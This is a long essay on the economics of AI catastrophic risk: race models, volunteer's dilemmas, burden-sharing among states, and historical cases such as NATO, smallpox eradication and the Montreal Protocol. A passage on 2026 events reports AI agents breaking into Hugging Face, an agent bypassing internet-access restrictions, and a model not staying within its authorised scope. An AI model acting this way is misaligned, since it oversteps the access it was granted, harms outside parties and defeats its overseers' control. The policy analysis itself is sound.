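The required fall in risk is still small, about 0.015 percentage points on the cautious values, the same as for any other $100 billion cost. But a government cannot easily know whether its restraint would lower the worldwide risk at all, since that depends on what its rivals do next. According to Barrett's table, which AI Impacts reproduces, enforcement is not normally a problem for best-shot goods but is difficult for mutual restraint. Restraint needs no system for sharing costs, though.

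*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of work on AI safety and AI ethics, found that researchers writing about competition in AI largely agree that it undermines safety. They mainly disagree about whether developers and states can make cooperation credible and enforceable.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, each company devotes a larger share to speed as more companies enter. Beyond a certain number, companies keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A catastrophe would hurt a company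 even if it had dropped out, so it might as well stay in and hope to win.

In the same model, when one company credibly commits to going slower, its rivals have less reason to hurry and slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. A government could use this effect by funding a cautious public AI project, which would encourage private competitors to be more careful. Restraint by one country would then remove more risk than its own developers create, whereas it would remove less if foreign companies took over the business. But a government that might lose the next election can't easily make a believable promise to hold back for ten years.

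### When the shared loss drops out of the decision

Tan (2026) is more pessimistic in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which uses real-options theory, the study of when to make an investment that cannot be undone. Normally, a larger possible loss is a stronger reason to wait. Tan argues that this reason disappears when everyone shares the loss but the winner takes most of the prize.

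Two identical countries are close to deploying AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and the countries divide a prize V. The leader gets 1 − S of it and the follower gets S, which Tan takes to be close to zero. With probability 1 − π there is a catastrophe that costs each country D. The expected payoffs are

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

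Both lines contain (1 − π)D, so it disappears when a country subtracts one from the other. Deploying first is better than following whenever

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

and D is not in the formula. In this invented example, the prize is $10 trillion, the cost of deployment is $1 trillion, the chance of safety is 80 percent and the follower gets nothing.

| Expected payoff, $ trillion | Catastrophe costs each country $50 trillion | Catastrophe costs each country $100 trillion |
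|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −3 | −13 |
| Let the rival deploy | −10 | −20 |
| Advantage of deploying first | 7 | 7 |

A country expects to lose if it deploys, but to lose more if it lets its rival deploy. Doubling the size of the catastrophe does not change which option is worse, because both outcomes get worse by the same amount.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which countries deploy despite expecting a loss. If a catastrophe costs $50 trillion, a country prefers to lead rather than follow once the prize exceeds $1.25 trillion, but expects a net gain only above $13.75 trillion. Doubling the loss widens the region, because it raises the second threshold to $26.25 trillion and leaves the first unchanged. With the original $50 trillion loss, a planner who cared about both countries would count both losses and deploy only if the prize reached $26.25 trillion.

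Tan lists the assumption that the two countries would suffer equal losses as a limitation, but the cancellation does not need it. Each country compares its own loss if it leads with its own loss if it follows, so the loss cancels even if China's is four times America's. In this model, a country's share of the harm has no effect on whether it deploys. Even a country containing the world's whole population would gain nothing from restraint, because its restraint would not prevent the catastrophe.

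The cancellation assumes that the rival will deploy if the country waits. Suppose instead that the rival deploys only with probability q, and that otherwise nobody deploys and both countries get zero. In the $50 trillion case, waiting has an expected payoff of −10q and deploying has a payoff of −3, so waiting is better if q is below 30 percent. In the $100 trillion case, waiting is better if q is below 65 percent. A larger catastrophe therefore does deter deployment if the rival might also hold back.

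This explains why Tan reaches a different conclusion from a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which found that mutual restraint can be stable if the cost of a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. In the RAND model, two countries decide whether to cooperate before the race begins, whereas Tan assumes the race is under way and the rival will keep going. With the numbers in the table, if both countries were holding back, neither would have a reason to deploy, because doing so would change its payoff from zero to a loss of $3 trillion.

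The cancellation also requires the chance of a catastrophe to be the same whoever deploys, an assumption that Tan relaxes. If a country believes that its own system is safe with probability 80 percent and its rival's with probability 70 percent, it gains a further 0.1 × D by leading, or $5 trillion in the first case. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". The people most afraid of a catastrophe therefore have the strongest reason to race, provided they trust themselves more than their rivals. If the rival's system were safe with probability 95 percent, however, the country would do slightly better by letting the rival go first.

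Assuming that the winner takes nearly everything makes racing attractive at much smaller prizes, though the cancellation can occur without that assumption. If the two countries shared the prize equally, neither would ever gain by going first. Several companies now have models of similar strength, which suggests that second place is worth a good deal. That could change if AI systems became able to improve themselves quickly.

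Tan proposes liability for companies that deploy uncertified systems and agreements to share the prize. Full liability would have to be twice D, which is more than anyone could pay, but a smaller amount would still help. If one country imposed liability alone, it would slow only the developers that country could reach.

### Restraint in practice during 2026

AI companies paused or delayed training several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training and a longer delay to its largest planned run, which it restarted on 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

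OpenAI went further in September, after one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access. According to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026), the company paused all other training and tool use by its most capable models. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) reports that days later it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

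Taken literally, Tan's model would not predict these pauses, because a company that pauses lets its rivals go first. But each pause followed evidence about the company's own systems, and a developer that learns its system is less safe than its rivals' has less reason to lead. Companies also face lawsuits, investigations and lost customers if their systems attack somebody, and these private costs don't cancel. The pauses are therefore good evidence that a company will stop when its own product misbehaves, but weak evidence that it would give up its position to reduce a risk that others also create.

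Competitors kept releasing models. Google announced its newest one, with restricted access, less than a week after OpenAI's September pause became public (*Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 9to5Google, September 2026).

Companies' longer-term promises depend more openly on their rivals. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors, Transformer (February 2026) reported in *The end of voluntary pauses*. Mengesha discusses a provision that lets Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. Mengesha approves of the provision because it is conditional and public, but points out that it relaxes a commitment and does not reduce the harm.

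Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a similar position in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He called for outside evaluators at AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed on its own to admitting evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, September 2026). Neither company promised to slow down if others did not. Admitting evaluators puts a company at little disadvantage in the race, so it is unsurprising that this was the step Anthropic took alone.

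The American government has been less willing to hold back. President Trump promised not to hinder AI (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*). On the same day, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it has no legal force.

The United States and China have at least begun to talk about AI. Bucknall and colleagues describe earlier steps, including a government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and an agreement that November to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). The next exchange is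 due by November.

The channel and the dialogue do not limit what developers may build, but they could change each government's estimate of q, the chance that its rival will carry on if it holds back. In the example with a $50 trillion catastrophe, lowering that estimate from 50 to 20 percent would make waiting the better choice. Talks are unlikely to lower it that much unless each side can check what the other is doing.

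## What happens when several countries could each afford to pay

More than one country can pass Olson's test. Under cautious assumptions, the $400 billion package that removes 0.1 percentage points of risk is worth $646 billion to Americans and $427 billion to people in China. Either country would gain by paying the whole bill, but it would gain more if the other paid. Each has a reason to wait, and if both wait, the package goes unfunded and nobody is protected.

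### The waiting game

Suppose the package is all-or-nothing and a second copy would add no protection. The table gives each country's net gain in billions of dollars.

| | China pays | China does not |
|---|---|---|
| **The US pays** | US +246, China +27 | US +246, China +427 |
| **The US does not** | US +646, China +27 | US 0, China 0 |

Each country's best choice depends on what the other does, unlike in ordinary free riding, where a country does best by keeping its money regardless. The United States is $246 billion better off paying if China doesn't, but $400 billion better off keeping its money if China pays. The game has two stable outcomes, or equilibria, in which neither country could do better by changing only its own choice. The United States pays alone in one, and China pays alone in the other. The two countries together gain $673 billion either way, but each prefers that the other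 pay.

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, described this kind of game and compared it to an emergency in which every bystander hopes that somebody else will help. There is also a third equilibrium, called a mixed equilibrium, in which each country is unsure what the other will do. Let q be the chance that the United States does not pay. China gains $27 billion for certain by paying, and an average of $427 billion × (1 − q) by waiting. These are equal when

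q = 400 / 427 = 94%

The same calculation for the United States gives a 62 percent chance (400 / 646) that China does not pay. The chance that nobody pays is therefore 0.94 × 0.62, or 58 percent. On average, each country gains only as much as it would by paying for certain, so together they gain $400 billion less than if exactly one of them paid.

Countries are less likely to all wait for someone else to pay when the package is worth more to them. If an American life is valued at $13.7 million and a Chinese life at $2.1 million, the package is worth about $1.26 trillion to the United States and $840 billion to China, and the chance that nobody pays falls to 15 percent.

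In the mixed equilibrium, the United States pays only 6 percent of the time and China pays 38 percent of the time, even though the United States gains more from the package. *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Diekmann 1993) called this result paradoxical and tested it on students in Mannheim. The good was worth 100 points to every player, but "strong" players could supply it at a lower cost than "weak" ones. When the costs were 10 and 50 points, 5 percent of strong players and 81 percent of their weak partners refused to pay. When the costs were 40 and 50 points, the rates were 33 and 55 percent. Multiplying the two rates in each case suggests that nobody would pay in about 4 percent of the unequal pairs and 18 percent of the nearly equal ones.

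The students seem to have treated the difference in strength as a hint about who should act. Governments might do the same, which in this example would suggest that the United States should act. But the hint had less effect in groups of five, where 70 percent of strong players with a cost of 40 refused to pay. In Diekmann's theory, larger groups are also more likely to end up with nobody paying when all the players are alike. If each player's cost is 62 percent of its benefit, that chance rises from 38 percent with two players to 55 percent with five.

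Delay may also determine which country pays. Suppose the package would protect people evenly over a decade but costs $400 billion whenever it starts. After a year's delay, it would still be worth $581 billion to the United States but only about $384 billion to China, which would no longer gain by paying. An American government that understood this would have no reason to wait for China. But if most of the cost is annual spending, a delay also reduces the cost, and each country can keep waiting for the other to pay.

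### When each country can choose how much to spend

Most programmes can be larger or smaller. Suppose the same values, $646 billion and $427 billion, are now what each country would gain from eliminating all the removable risk, and every $100 billion spent halves the removable risk that remains.

| Whose benefit counts | Best total spending | Removable risk left |
|---|---|---|
| China's | $157 billion | 34% |
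| The United States' | $216 billion | 22% |
| Both countries' | $289 billion | 13% |

If China spent $100 billion, the United States would add only $116 billion, because at a total of $216 billion the last dollar brings Americans one dollar of benefit. That same dollar brings China 427 / 646 of a dollar, or 66 cents. China would therefore cut back, and the United States would make up the difference. The only stable outcome is for the United States to spend $216 billion and China nothing.

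*On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) showed that voluntary contributions have a single equilibrium under very weak assumptions. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) reached the same result as the example above, using two invented allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Both countries face the same costs, but Big Atlantis values defence more, so it buys as much as it would have bought alone and Little Atlantis buys none.

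Under Olson's rule, a country with share F stops spending when the world's return on its last dollar falls to 1/F dollars. The country with the largest share, F₁, therefore stops last. Once it has stopped, a country with a smaller share, F₂, would get back only F₂ / F₁ dollars from spending another dollar, which is less than one. The largest beneficiary therefore pays the entire cost, and the other countries pay nothing.

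Olson described this as the small exploiting the great. "Exploiting" is a little misleading, since nobody forces the large country to pay and it still comes out ahead. In the example, the United States gains $285 billion after paying, while China gains $332 billion even though it values the protection less.

This extreme result ignores income effects, the tendency of a country to become less willing to spend as it gives up more of its income. Ignoring them is reasonable here because $216 billion is only about 0.07 percent of a decade's American GDP. If protection cost several percent of GDP, the largest country might stop spending earlier and others might contribute, but the burden would still be uneven. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, show that when contributors have the same tastes, each gives all income above a common level. If that level is $50,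 a person with $100 gives $50 and a person with $60 gives $10.

### When one country's money displaces another's

Displacement is complete when China's $100 billion reduces American spending by $100 billion, leaving the total unchanged. Bergstrom and his co-authors found a similar effect when small amounts of wealth move between people who already contribute. The increase in giving by those who become richer exactly offsets the decrease by those who become poorer. Andreoni and Kanbur (2007), in *Guest editor's introduction*, list a related surprising result: a lump-sum tax on givers that pays for a public good completely displaces their private gifts.

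One country's spending replaces another's dollar for dollar only if several conditions hold. Protection must depend only on total spending, so a Chinese dollar must buy as much of it as an American one. Neither government can care about getting credit for the work. The country that cuts back must also have planned to spend at least as much as the other country adds. If China spent $300 billion, the United States could cut its $216 billion only to zero, so the total would rise by $84 billion. Faias and colleagues make the same point about transfers of wealth, which change the total if they involve people who contribute nothing or cause contributors to stop contributing.

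Displacement is also incomplete when income effects matter. Free protection from an ally is like extra income, and a country may spend part of that gain, or in the extreme case all of it, on more protection. Olson and Zeckhauser thought the extreme case could happen in an all-out war, and noted that Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 as the American contribution grew. Barbieri and Malueg found that when people do not know how much others value the good, displacement can be less than, equal to or more than one for one.

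The condition most likely to fail for AI is that the countries' efforts are interchangeable. Olson and Zeckhauser (1967), in *Collective Goods, Comparative Advantage, and Alliance Efficiency*, discuss the example of vaccination. If a shot for B protects A exactly as well as a shot for A, then A buys one fewer for every shot B gets. If B's shots are a poor substitute, A has less reason to cut back. One country's inspections of AI laboratories are a poor substitute for another's, because an American inspector in California does nothing about a careless laboratory in Shanghai.

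Suppose half the removable risk comes from American developers and half from Chinese developers, and each government can act only at home. Every $50 billion spent in a country halves the remaining removable risk from that country's developers, so money is as effective as before.

| | Efforts are interchangeable | Each country can act only at home |
|---|---|---|
| American spending | $216 billion | $108 billion |
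| Chinese spending | 0 | $78 billion |
| Removable risk left | 22% | 28% |
| American net gain | $285 billion | $357 billion |
| Chinese net gain | $332 billion | $229 billion |

The United States now pays 58 percent of the cost and gets 60 percent of the two countries' benefit, so the exploitation disappears. But the world has less protection, because removing the Chinese part of the risk depends on China, which values removing it less than the United States does. If the two efforts reinforced each other, as with a weakest-link good, American spending could even encourage Chinese spending.

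### Who the largest beneficiary is

Under the theory, which country pays depends on how one values lives. If the benefit is measured by head count, India would pay first, very narrowly ahead of China, and the United States would pay nothing. If it is measured in money, the United States has the largest share at market exchange rates, but China can overtake it at purchasing power parity.

Money is the better guide to what governments will do, for the same reason that the Indian value of a statistical life is the right one for an Indian budget. Olson and Zeckhauser observed that their sharing rule would be very regressive if the largest ally had the lowest income per head. Making India pay would be clearly regressive, since its income per head is about a thirtieth of that of the United States at market exchange rates.

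A country's incentive to pay depends on cost as much as benefit. The United States gets back $1.62 for each dollar it spends on the $400 billion package, while China gets back $1.07. If lower wages let China supply the same package for less than $264 billion, China would get back more per dollar than the United States. China would then pay first if countries could adjust how much they spend.

The two governments could therefore easily disagree about which of them should pay. American officials could point out that China has four times as many people, and Chinese officials could point to America's higher income and more advanced AI companies. Neither argument is unreasonable, so the governments would find it harder to settle on one payer without talking.

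### What an agreement adds

Countries that pay together can weigh their combined benefit against the cost. The table starts with the United States and adds the other large beneficiaries one at a time, using 2026 population shares. The last column applies the 1/F threshold to the combined share.

| Who pays | Combined share | Worldwide ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.2% | 24 |
| United States and China | 21.2% | 4.7 |
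| Those two and the European Union | 26.6% | 3.8 |
| Those three and India | 44.4% | 2.3 |

Adding China to the United States lowers the required ratio by 19, then adding the European Union lowers it by about 1 more and adding India by about another 1.5. The first drop is so large because China alone needs a ratio of only 5.9, which an agreement with the United States reduces to 4.7. If lives in each country are instead valued at that country's own figure, converted at market exchange rates, the United States and China together have about 43 percent of the world's benefit and need a ratio of 2.3, compared with 3.8 for the United States alone.

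An agreement matters most for projects that no country would fund alone, such as the 0.1-point reduction if it costs $1 trillion. That reduction is worth $1.073 trillion to the United States and China together, but each country has to pay less than it gains. If they split the cost equally, China would pay $500 billion for a benefit of $427 billion. If they split it in proportion to benefit, the United States would pay $602 billion and China $398 billion, for net gains of $44 billion and $29 billion.

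Harrison (2019), in *The Cold War*, a set of lectures on military alliances, gives a similar table for two allies who split the cost if both take part. If one ally's benefit exceeds the full cost, the other can hope that ally will pay for everything. If neither ally's benefit exceeds the full cost, each does best by refusing to pay, whatever the other does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. The $1 trillion project falls into the second case, so each country needs confidence that the other will pay its share.

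An agreement on the $400 billion package can settle who pays, so that the countries stop waiting for each other, but it adds no new project. If countries can instead choose how much to spend, full cooperation would raise total spending from $216 billion to $289 billion. The two countries' combined net gain would rise by only about $22 billion, because the United States would already be buying most of the worthwhile protection without cooperation.

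### The smallest coalition that gains by paying

When no country would pay alone, one can look for the smallest group that would gain by paying even if every other country free rides. For the $1 trillion project, the United States and China are enough. If all lives count equally, a programme that returned $4 to the world for each dollar spent would need a coalition with more than 25 percent of the world's people. India and China together have 34.8 percent. At a return of $2.50, they would also need the European Union.

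As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a group of countries that could each afford to pay has its own collective action problem. Its members may resent paying for protection that outsiders get free, but withholding it to punish the outsiders would also harm the members. Each member also has to decide whether to pay or leave it to the others.

That last problem is fairly mild if the coalition is only just large enough to pay for the project. If either the United States or China withdraws from the $1 trillion project, the project fails and that country loses its own net gain. A larger coalition can be less stable. Suppose the European Union also joins and would gain $500 billion, which corresponds to about $4 million per life. The table assumes that members share the cost in proportion to their benefits.

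| | Net gain if all three pay | What happens if this member leaves | Its net gain after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $235 billion | China and the EU gain too little to continue | 0 |
| China | $156 billion | The US and the EU can still gain by paying | $427 billion |
| European Union | $182 billion | The US and China can still gain by paying | $500 billion |

China and the European Union each want to leave the coalition if the other stays, but if both leave, nobody pays. The same waiting game therefore arises among the coalition's three members, though the United States can't wait for the other two to pay.

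Economists who study environmental treaties use a similar test. An agreement with one coalition is stable if it is profitable, no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* explains that two separate coalitions would have to satisfy eight conditions instead of three, because members might also switch sides. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) finds in two models that treaties with no outside enforcer can achieve little when many countries share the resource. Later work produced a consensus that stable coalitions are small unless the gains from cooperation are small. *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) cautions that this consensus rests on models with particular mathematical forms. The consensus is therefore a reason to doubt large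 coalitions, but it does not prove that they must fail.

Many treaties include a minimum participation clause, which delays the obligations until enough countries have signed. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice explain in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* why countries tempted to free ride would accept one. In the three-member example, a clause requiring all three signatures would mean that any one refusal stops the treaty from taking effect. But if the European Union refused, the United States and China could still gain $73 billion by dropping the clause and going ahead, so the European Union might not believe they would stick to it.

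### Moving first and offering to match

A country can try to leave the spending to others by committing early to spend nothing. In the example with adjustable spending, suppose Congress bars any American spending for the decade and China believes the ban will last. China then does best by spending $157 billion. The United States gains $428 billion instead of $285 billion, but the world gets less protection. If China commits first instead, the United States spends $216 billion, as it would have anyway.

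Varian derived this pattern for two people in *Sequential Provision of Public Goods* (1989). If the person who values the good less moves first, the total contributed does not change, but if the person who values it more moves first, the total may fall. He also found that the person who values the good less would always bid more for the right to go first. In this example, China would pay up to $205 billion for that right and the United States up to $142 billion.

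People do not follow the theory exactly. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* confirmed experimentally that taking turns lowers the total, but players who moved second sometimes punished a low first contribution by giving less than would have been best for themselves. First movers responded by giving more and gained no advantage from going first. In *Endogenous Move Structure and Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (2010), players who could choose when to contribute avoided the order in which the person with the most to gain commits to giving little. A Chinese government might likewise refuse to rescue a programme that the United States had deliberately abandoned, even if refusing left its own people somewhat worse off.

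A matching offer has the opposite aim. If the United States promises to add $1.51 for every dollar China spends, each dollar of total spending costs China 40 cents, so China wants to keep spending until the total reaches $289 billion. China pays $115 billion and the United States pays $174 billion, and the American net gain rises from $285 billion to $385 billion.

China's net gain is $254 billion, less than the $332 billion it gets when the United States pays for everything. China still accepts if both countries must choose their payments at the same time, because every dollar it adds buys $2.51 of protection. But if it can refuse first and expects the United States to spend $216 billion anyway, it gains more by refusing. The American offer therefore works only if China doubts that the United States would pay alone.

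Boadway, Song and Tremblay (2006), in *Commitment and Matching Contributions to Public Goods*, study two countries that can each offer to match the other's contributions. The result is efficient when both can commit to their offers and their matching rates multiply to one, as $1.51 and 66 cents per dollar roughly do. Sometimes it is efficient even if only one country can commit, although the countries may then split the cost differently. They add that commitment can't be taken for granted, citing broken aid pledges and unmet promises under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change.

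### Different beliefs and distrust

A country's estimate of the risk can matter more than its population. Suppose Chinese officials think the $400 billion package would remove only half as much risk as the Americans expect. They would value it at about $214 billion and would not pay for it alone. If the Americans know this, they have no reason to wait for China to pay, so the United States pays. Disagreement can therefore help get the package funded, as long as at least one country remains convinced that it is worth the cost.

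This also gives governments a reason to sound less worried than they are. If either China or the United States could persuade the other that it considered AI safe, it might get protection without paying. Neither can see the other's private estimates, and published forecasts differ so much that almost any position would be believable. Superforecasters and specialists in the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of about seven on the AI risk up to 2050, which is a larger gap than the roughly fourfold difference between the Chinese and American populations.

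Distrust of a rival's work has a similar effect. If China pays for the package, the United States would normally wait and gain $646 billion. But suppose American officials think a Chinese programme has only a 30 percent chance of working. Waiting is then worth 0.3 × 646 = $194 billion, less than the $246 billion the United States gets by paying for a programme it trusts. The United States does better by paying if it puts the chance that China's programme works below 38 percent. The equivalent threshold for China is about 6 percent, because its net gain from paying is so small.

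Mild distrust therefore makes little difference, but a country that strongly distrusts its rival will pay for its own protection. If both countries distrusted each other enough, each would buy its own $400 billion package, for a total of $800 billion. Inspectors or shared test results could prevent some of that waste, but they could also make a rival's programme good enough to rely on, and each country might then go back to waiting for the other to pay.

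Rivalry could do more damage if safety work also made AI systems more capable. Harrison suggests distinguishing allies from rivals by how they react when another country raises its military spending. Allies tend to spend less, and rivals tend to spend more. If the American government saw a Chinese safety programme as help for Chinese developers, it might react as a rival does and push American companies to build more powerful systems, which could raise the risk that the Chinese programme had lowered.

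## How countries have behaved with other global public goods

Long before AI, countries had to choose between paying for a global public good themselves and waiting for others to pay. They faced this choice over defence, disease, the ozone layer, the climate and asteroids. The United States was the richest country involved in each case, so it was the most likely to act alone. The figures in the table are rough because they come from separate studies that measured benefits in different ways.

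| | US share of the benefit | US share of the cost | Did acting alone pay for the US? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO, 1964 | 60%, by national income | 71% | Probably, though nobody priced it |
| Smallpox eradication, 1967–79 | about 11% | about 11% | Yes, several times over |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 5% by head count, probably more | about 9% | Yes, on official estimates |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | about 12% | 96% | No |
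| Asteroid defence | 4.2% by head count | about 80% of three main missions | Yes at first, doubtful now |

### NATO

Olson and Zeckhauser tested their theory of alliances on NATO, whose members share protection against attack. If smaller members rely on the spending of larger ones, larger members should spend a larger fraction of their income on defence. In 1964 the United States spent 9.0 percent of its gross national product (GNP) on defence, Britain 7.0 percent, Belgium 3.7 percent and Luxembourg 1.7 percent.

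They ranked 14 members by GNP and by the fraction of it spent on defence, then calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.49 for 1964 and 0.635 for 1960, both statistically significant. Larger members still tended to spend a larger fraction after allowing for differences in income per head, so the pattern did not arise merely because they were richer.

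On these figures, the United States had 60 percent of the alliance's GNP and did 71 percent of its defence spending. This split is much less uneven than in the simplest version of the theory, where the largest beneficiary pays for everything. Portugal was the biggest exception. It had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7 percent of GNP on defence, more than any member except the United States. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, and its allies did not share that aim, so it could not leave the fighting to them. Leaving Portugal out raises the 1964 correlation to 0.73.

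NATO also paid for shared pipelines and supply depots, for which members agreed in advance what percentage of any spending each would cover. In 1960 the United States had 63 percent of the members' national income and 74 percent of their military spending, but it paid only 37 percent of these shared costs. Members with larger national incomes tended to spend a smaller fraction of that income on the facilities (a correlation of −0.54). A fixed percentage removes most of the reason to hold back, because a member that agrees to another dollar of spending pays only part of it. The smaller European members also had a private reason to contribute, because they kept the facilities built on their land.

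The pattern weakened after the mid-1960s. Sandler and Murdoch (2000), in *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond*, attribute this to changes in military strategy. Until 1966 NATO relied on the threat of American nuclear retaliation, which could protect fifteen countries as well as one. In 1967 it adopted "flexible response", which meant meeting an attack with conventional forces before resorting to nuclear weapons. An army guarding one stretch of border can't guard another, so a country that neglected its own forces became an inviting target. Each member therefore received a larger share of the benefit from its own spending.

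Sandler and Murdoch argue that nuclear modernisation made defence more of a shared good again in the 1980s. They found that large NATO members did not carry a disproportionate burden between 1990 and 1999, though the correlation between a member's size and its burden rose slightly late in the decade. They predicted that large members would again carry a disproportionate burden, and that this pattern would strengthen as NATO expanded.

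The prediction that larger allies bear a disproportionate share of defense spending has had mixed success in NATO. The United States still accounts for about 60 percent of allied military spending, with a little over half of allied GDP. But NATO estimates that in 2025 Poland spent about 4.5 percent of its GDP on defense and Lithuania 4.0 percent, compared with 3.2 percent for the United States. Both countries border Russian territory, and American forces based in the United States are a poor substitute for forces already in place there.

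Olson and Zeckhauser found weaker versions of the pattern outside NATO. Across 97 UN members, the correlation between GNP and how fully a country paid its assessed contribution was 0.40. For foreign aid by rich democracies, one dataset gave a strong correlation of 0.77 and another gave 0.44, which was not statistically significant. They suggested that European countries gave aid partly to advance their own interests in former colonies.

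### Smallpox eradication

The intensified global campaign against smallpox ran from 1967 to 1979. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, estimates that it cost about $23 million a year. International donors provided $98 million in total, and the countries where smallpox was still circulating provided $200 million.

The United States had no smallpox by then but was still vaccinating its own population, at a cost of about $150 million a year in 1968, which eradication would let it stop doing. Two years of savings would have covered the campaign's entire worldwide cost of $298 million, so the United States would have gained even by paying for all of it. If the savings had begun only after 12 years and were discounted at 7 percent, they would still have been worth about $950 million, more than three times the cost of the campaign.

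The United States paid about $32 million toward smallpox eradication, roughly 11 percent of the total. That happens to match its share of the worldwide savings, which are usually estimated at about $1.4 billion a year. The Center for Global Development calculates that the United States now recovers its contribution every 26 days.

In *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, Barrett (2007) estimates that the worldwide benefit of eradicating smallpox was more than 400 times the cost. He argues that, in theory, neither eradication nor its funding should have been vulnerable to free riding. Yet some countries couldn't eliminate the disease without help, and the campaign had trouble raising funds. In 1966 the World Health Assembly approved the budget for the intensified programme by only two votes.

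The reluctance came partly from doubt that the campaign would work. The World Health Organization (WHO) had been trying to eradicate malaria since 1955 and was failing, and its own director-general thought smallpox eradication was unrealistic. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* counts seven attempts to eradicate a human disease, and only the smallpox campaign has succeeded. Given the malaria campaign, a government might reasonably have thought success unlikely and discounted the expected savings accordingly.

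There was also less need for the United States to pay for everything. Smallpox was killing people in India and Bangladesh, so their governments had their own reasons to fight it, and local staff did most of the work by finding cases and vaccinating the people around them. Developing countries received about three-quarters of the savings and paid two-thirds of the cost. Eradication was also a weakest-link good, so American money alone could not have achieved it. A single country that refused to admit vaccinators could have kept the disease circulating.

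According to CSIS, the Cold War at first prevented the United States and the Soviet Union from working together on smallpox eradication, but competition for influence in poorer countries later became a major reason for both to take part. The Soviet Union had proposed eradication in 1958 and donated enormous quantities of vaccine. By taking part, each superpower got some credit that it would have lost if it had left the work to the other.

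### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in spray cans and refrigerators, destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein (2007) argues that the treaty succeeded largely because it was such a good bargain for the United States. The table shows the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates he reproduces, which count only American benefits and costs, in billions of 1985 dollars.

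| | Full agreement | United States alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to Americans | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Cost to Americans | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefit | 3,554 | 1,352 |

If the United States had cut its own CFCs without paying for other countries' cuts, it would have gained $65 for each dollar spent. Most of the benefit would have come from preventing skin cancer, which the EPA expected to kill over 5 million more Americans by 2165 if no country acted. But American cuts alone would mostly have delayed the damage to the ozone layer. The EPA expected 50 percent of the layer to be gone by 2100 with no controls, 49 percent with American controls only, and 1.2 percent with the Montreal Protocol.

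The US government acted early. It banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s, and the first international talks failed because European governments refused to follow. On the EPA's figures, the United States gained enough to make the 50 percent cut alone, but getting other countries to join was worth another $2.2 trillion to Americans at no extra cost. The government therefore still had strong reason to negotiate, and it did not settle for acting alone.

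The estimated benefit depends heavily on how it is measured. Sunstein also gives worldwide estimates based on a 1997 Canadian study, which put the benefits at about $1.13 trillion and the costs at $235 billion between 1987 and 2060. The American benefit in the EPA's table is three times as large as this worldwide estimate. The Canadian figures stop a century earlier than the EPA's and value each death at about $1 million.

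If Americans received a share of that total based only on their population, then about 5 percent of the world's, a full agreement would have been worth about $55 billion to them. If acting alone had secured the same fraction of the full agreement's benefits as in the EPA's estimates, it would have brought them $21 billion, equal to the cost. That is probably too pessimistic, because fair-skinned populations get more skin cancer and most of the damage would have come after 2060. Still, the case for acting alone was weaker than a benefit-cost ratio of 65 suggests.

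It is also unclear whether such numbers influenced anyone. The final version of EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), which modelled a case with American controls only, appeared almost a year after the treaty was signed. But the Council of Economic Advisers had earlier reached a similar conclusion, and a participant quoted by Sunstein called its study a major break in the argument within the Reagan administration. In May 1987 a paper for the White House's Domestic Policy Council (1987) described the aim as "an environmental policy in which the benefits outweigh the costs", and called the possible costs of inaction enormous.

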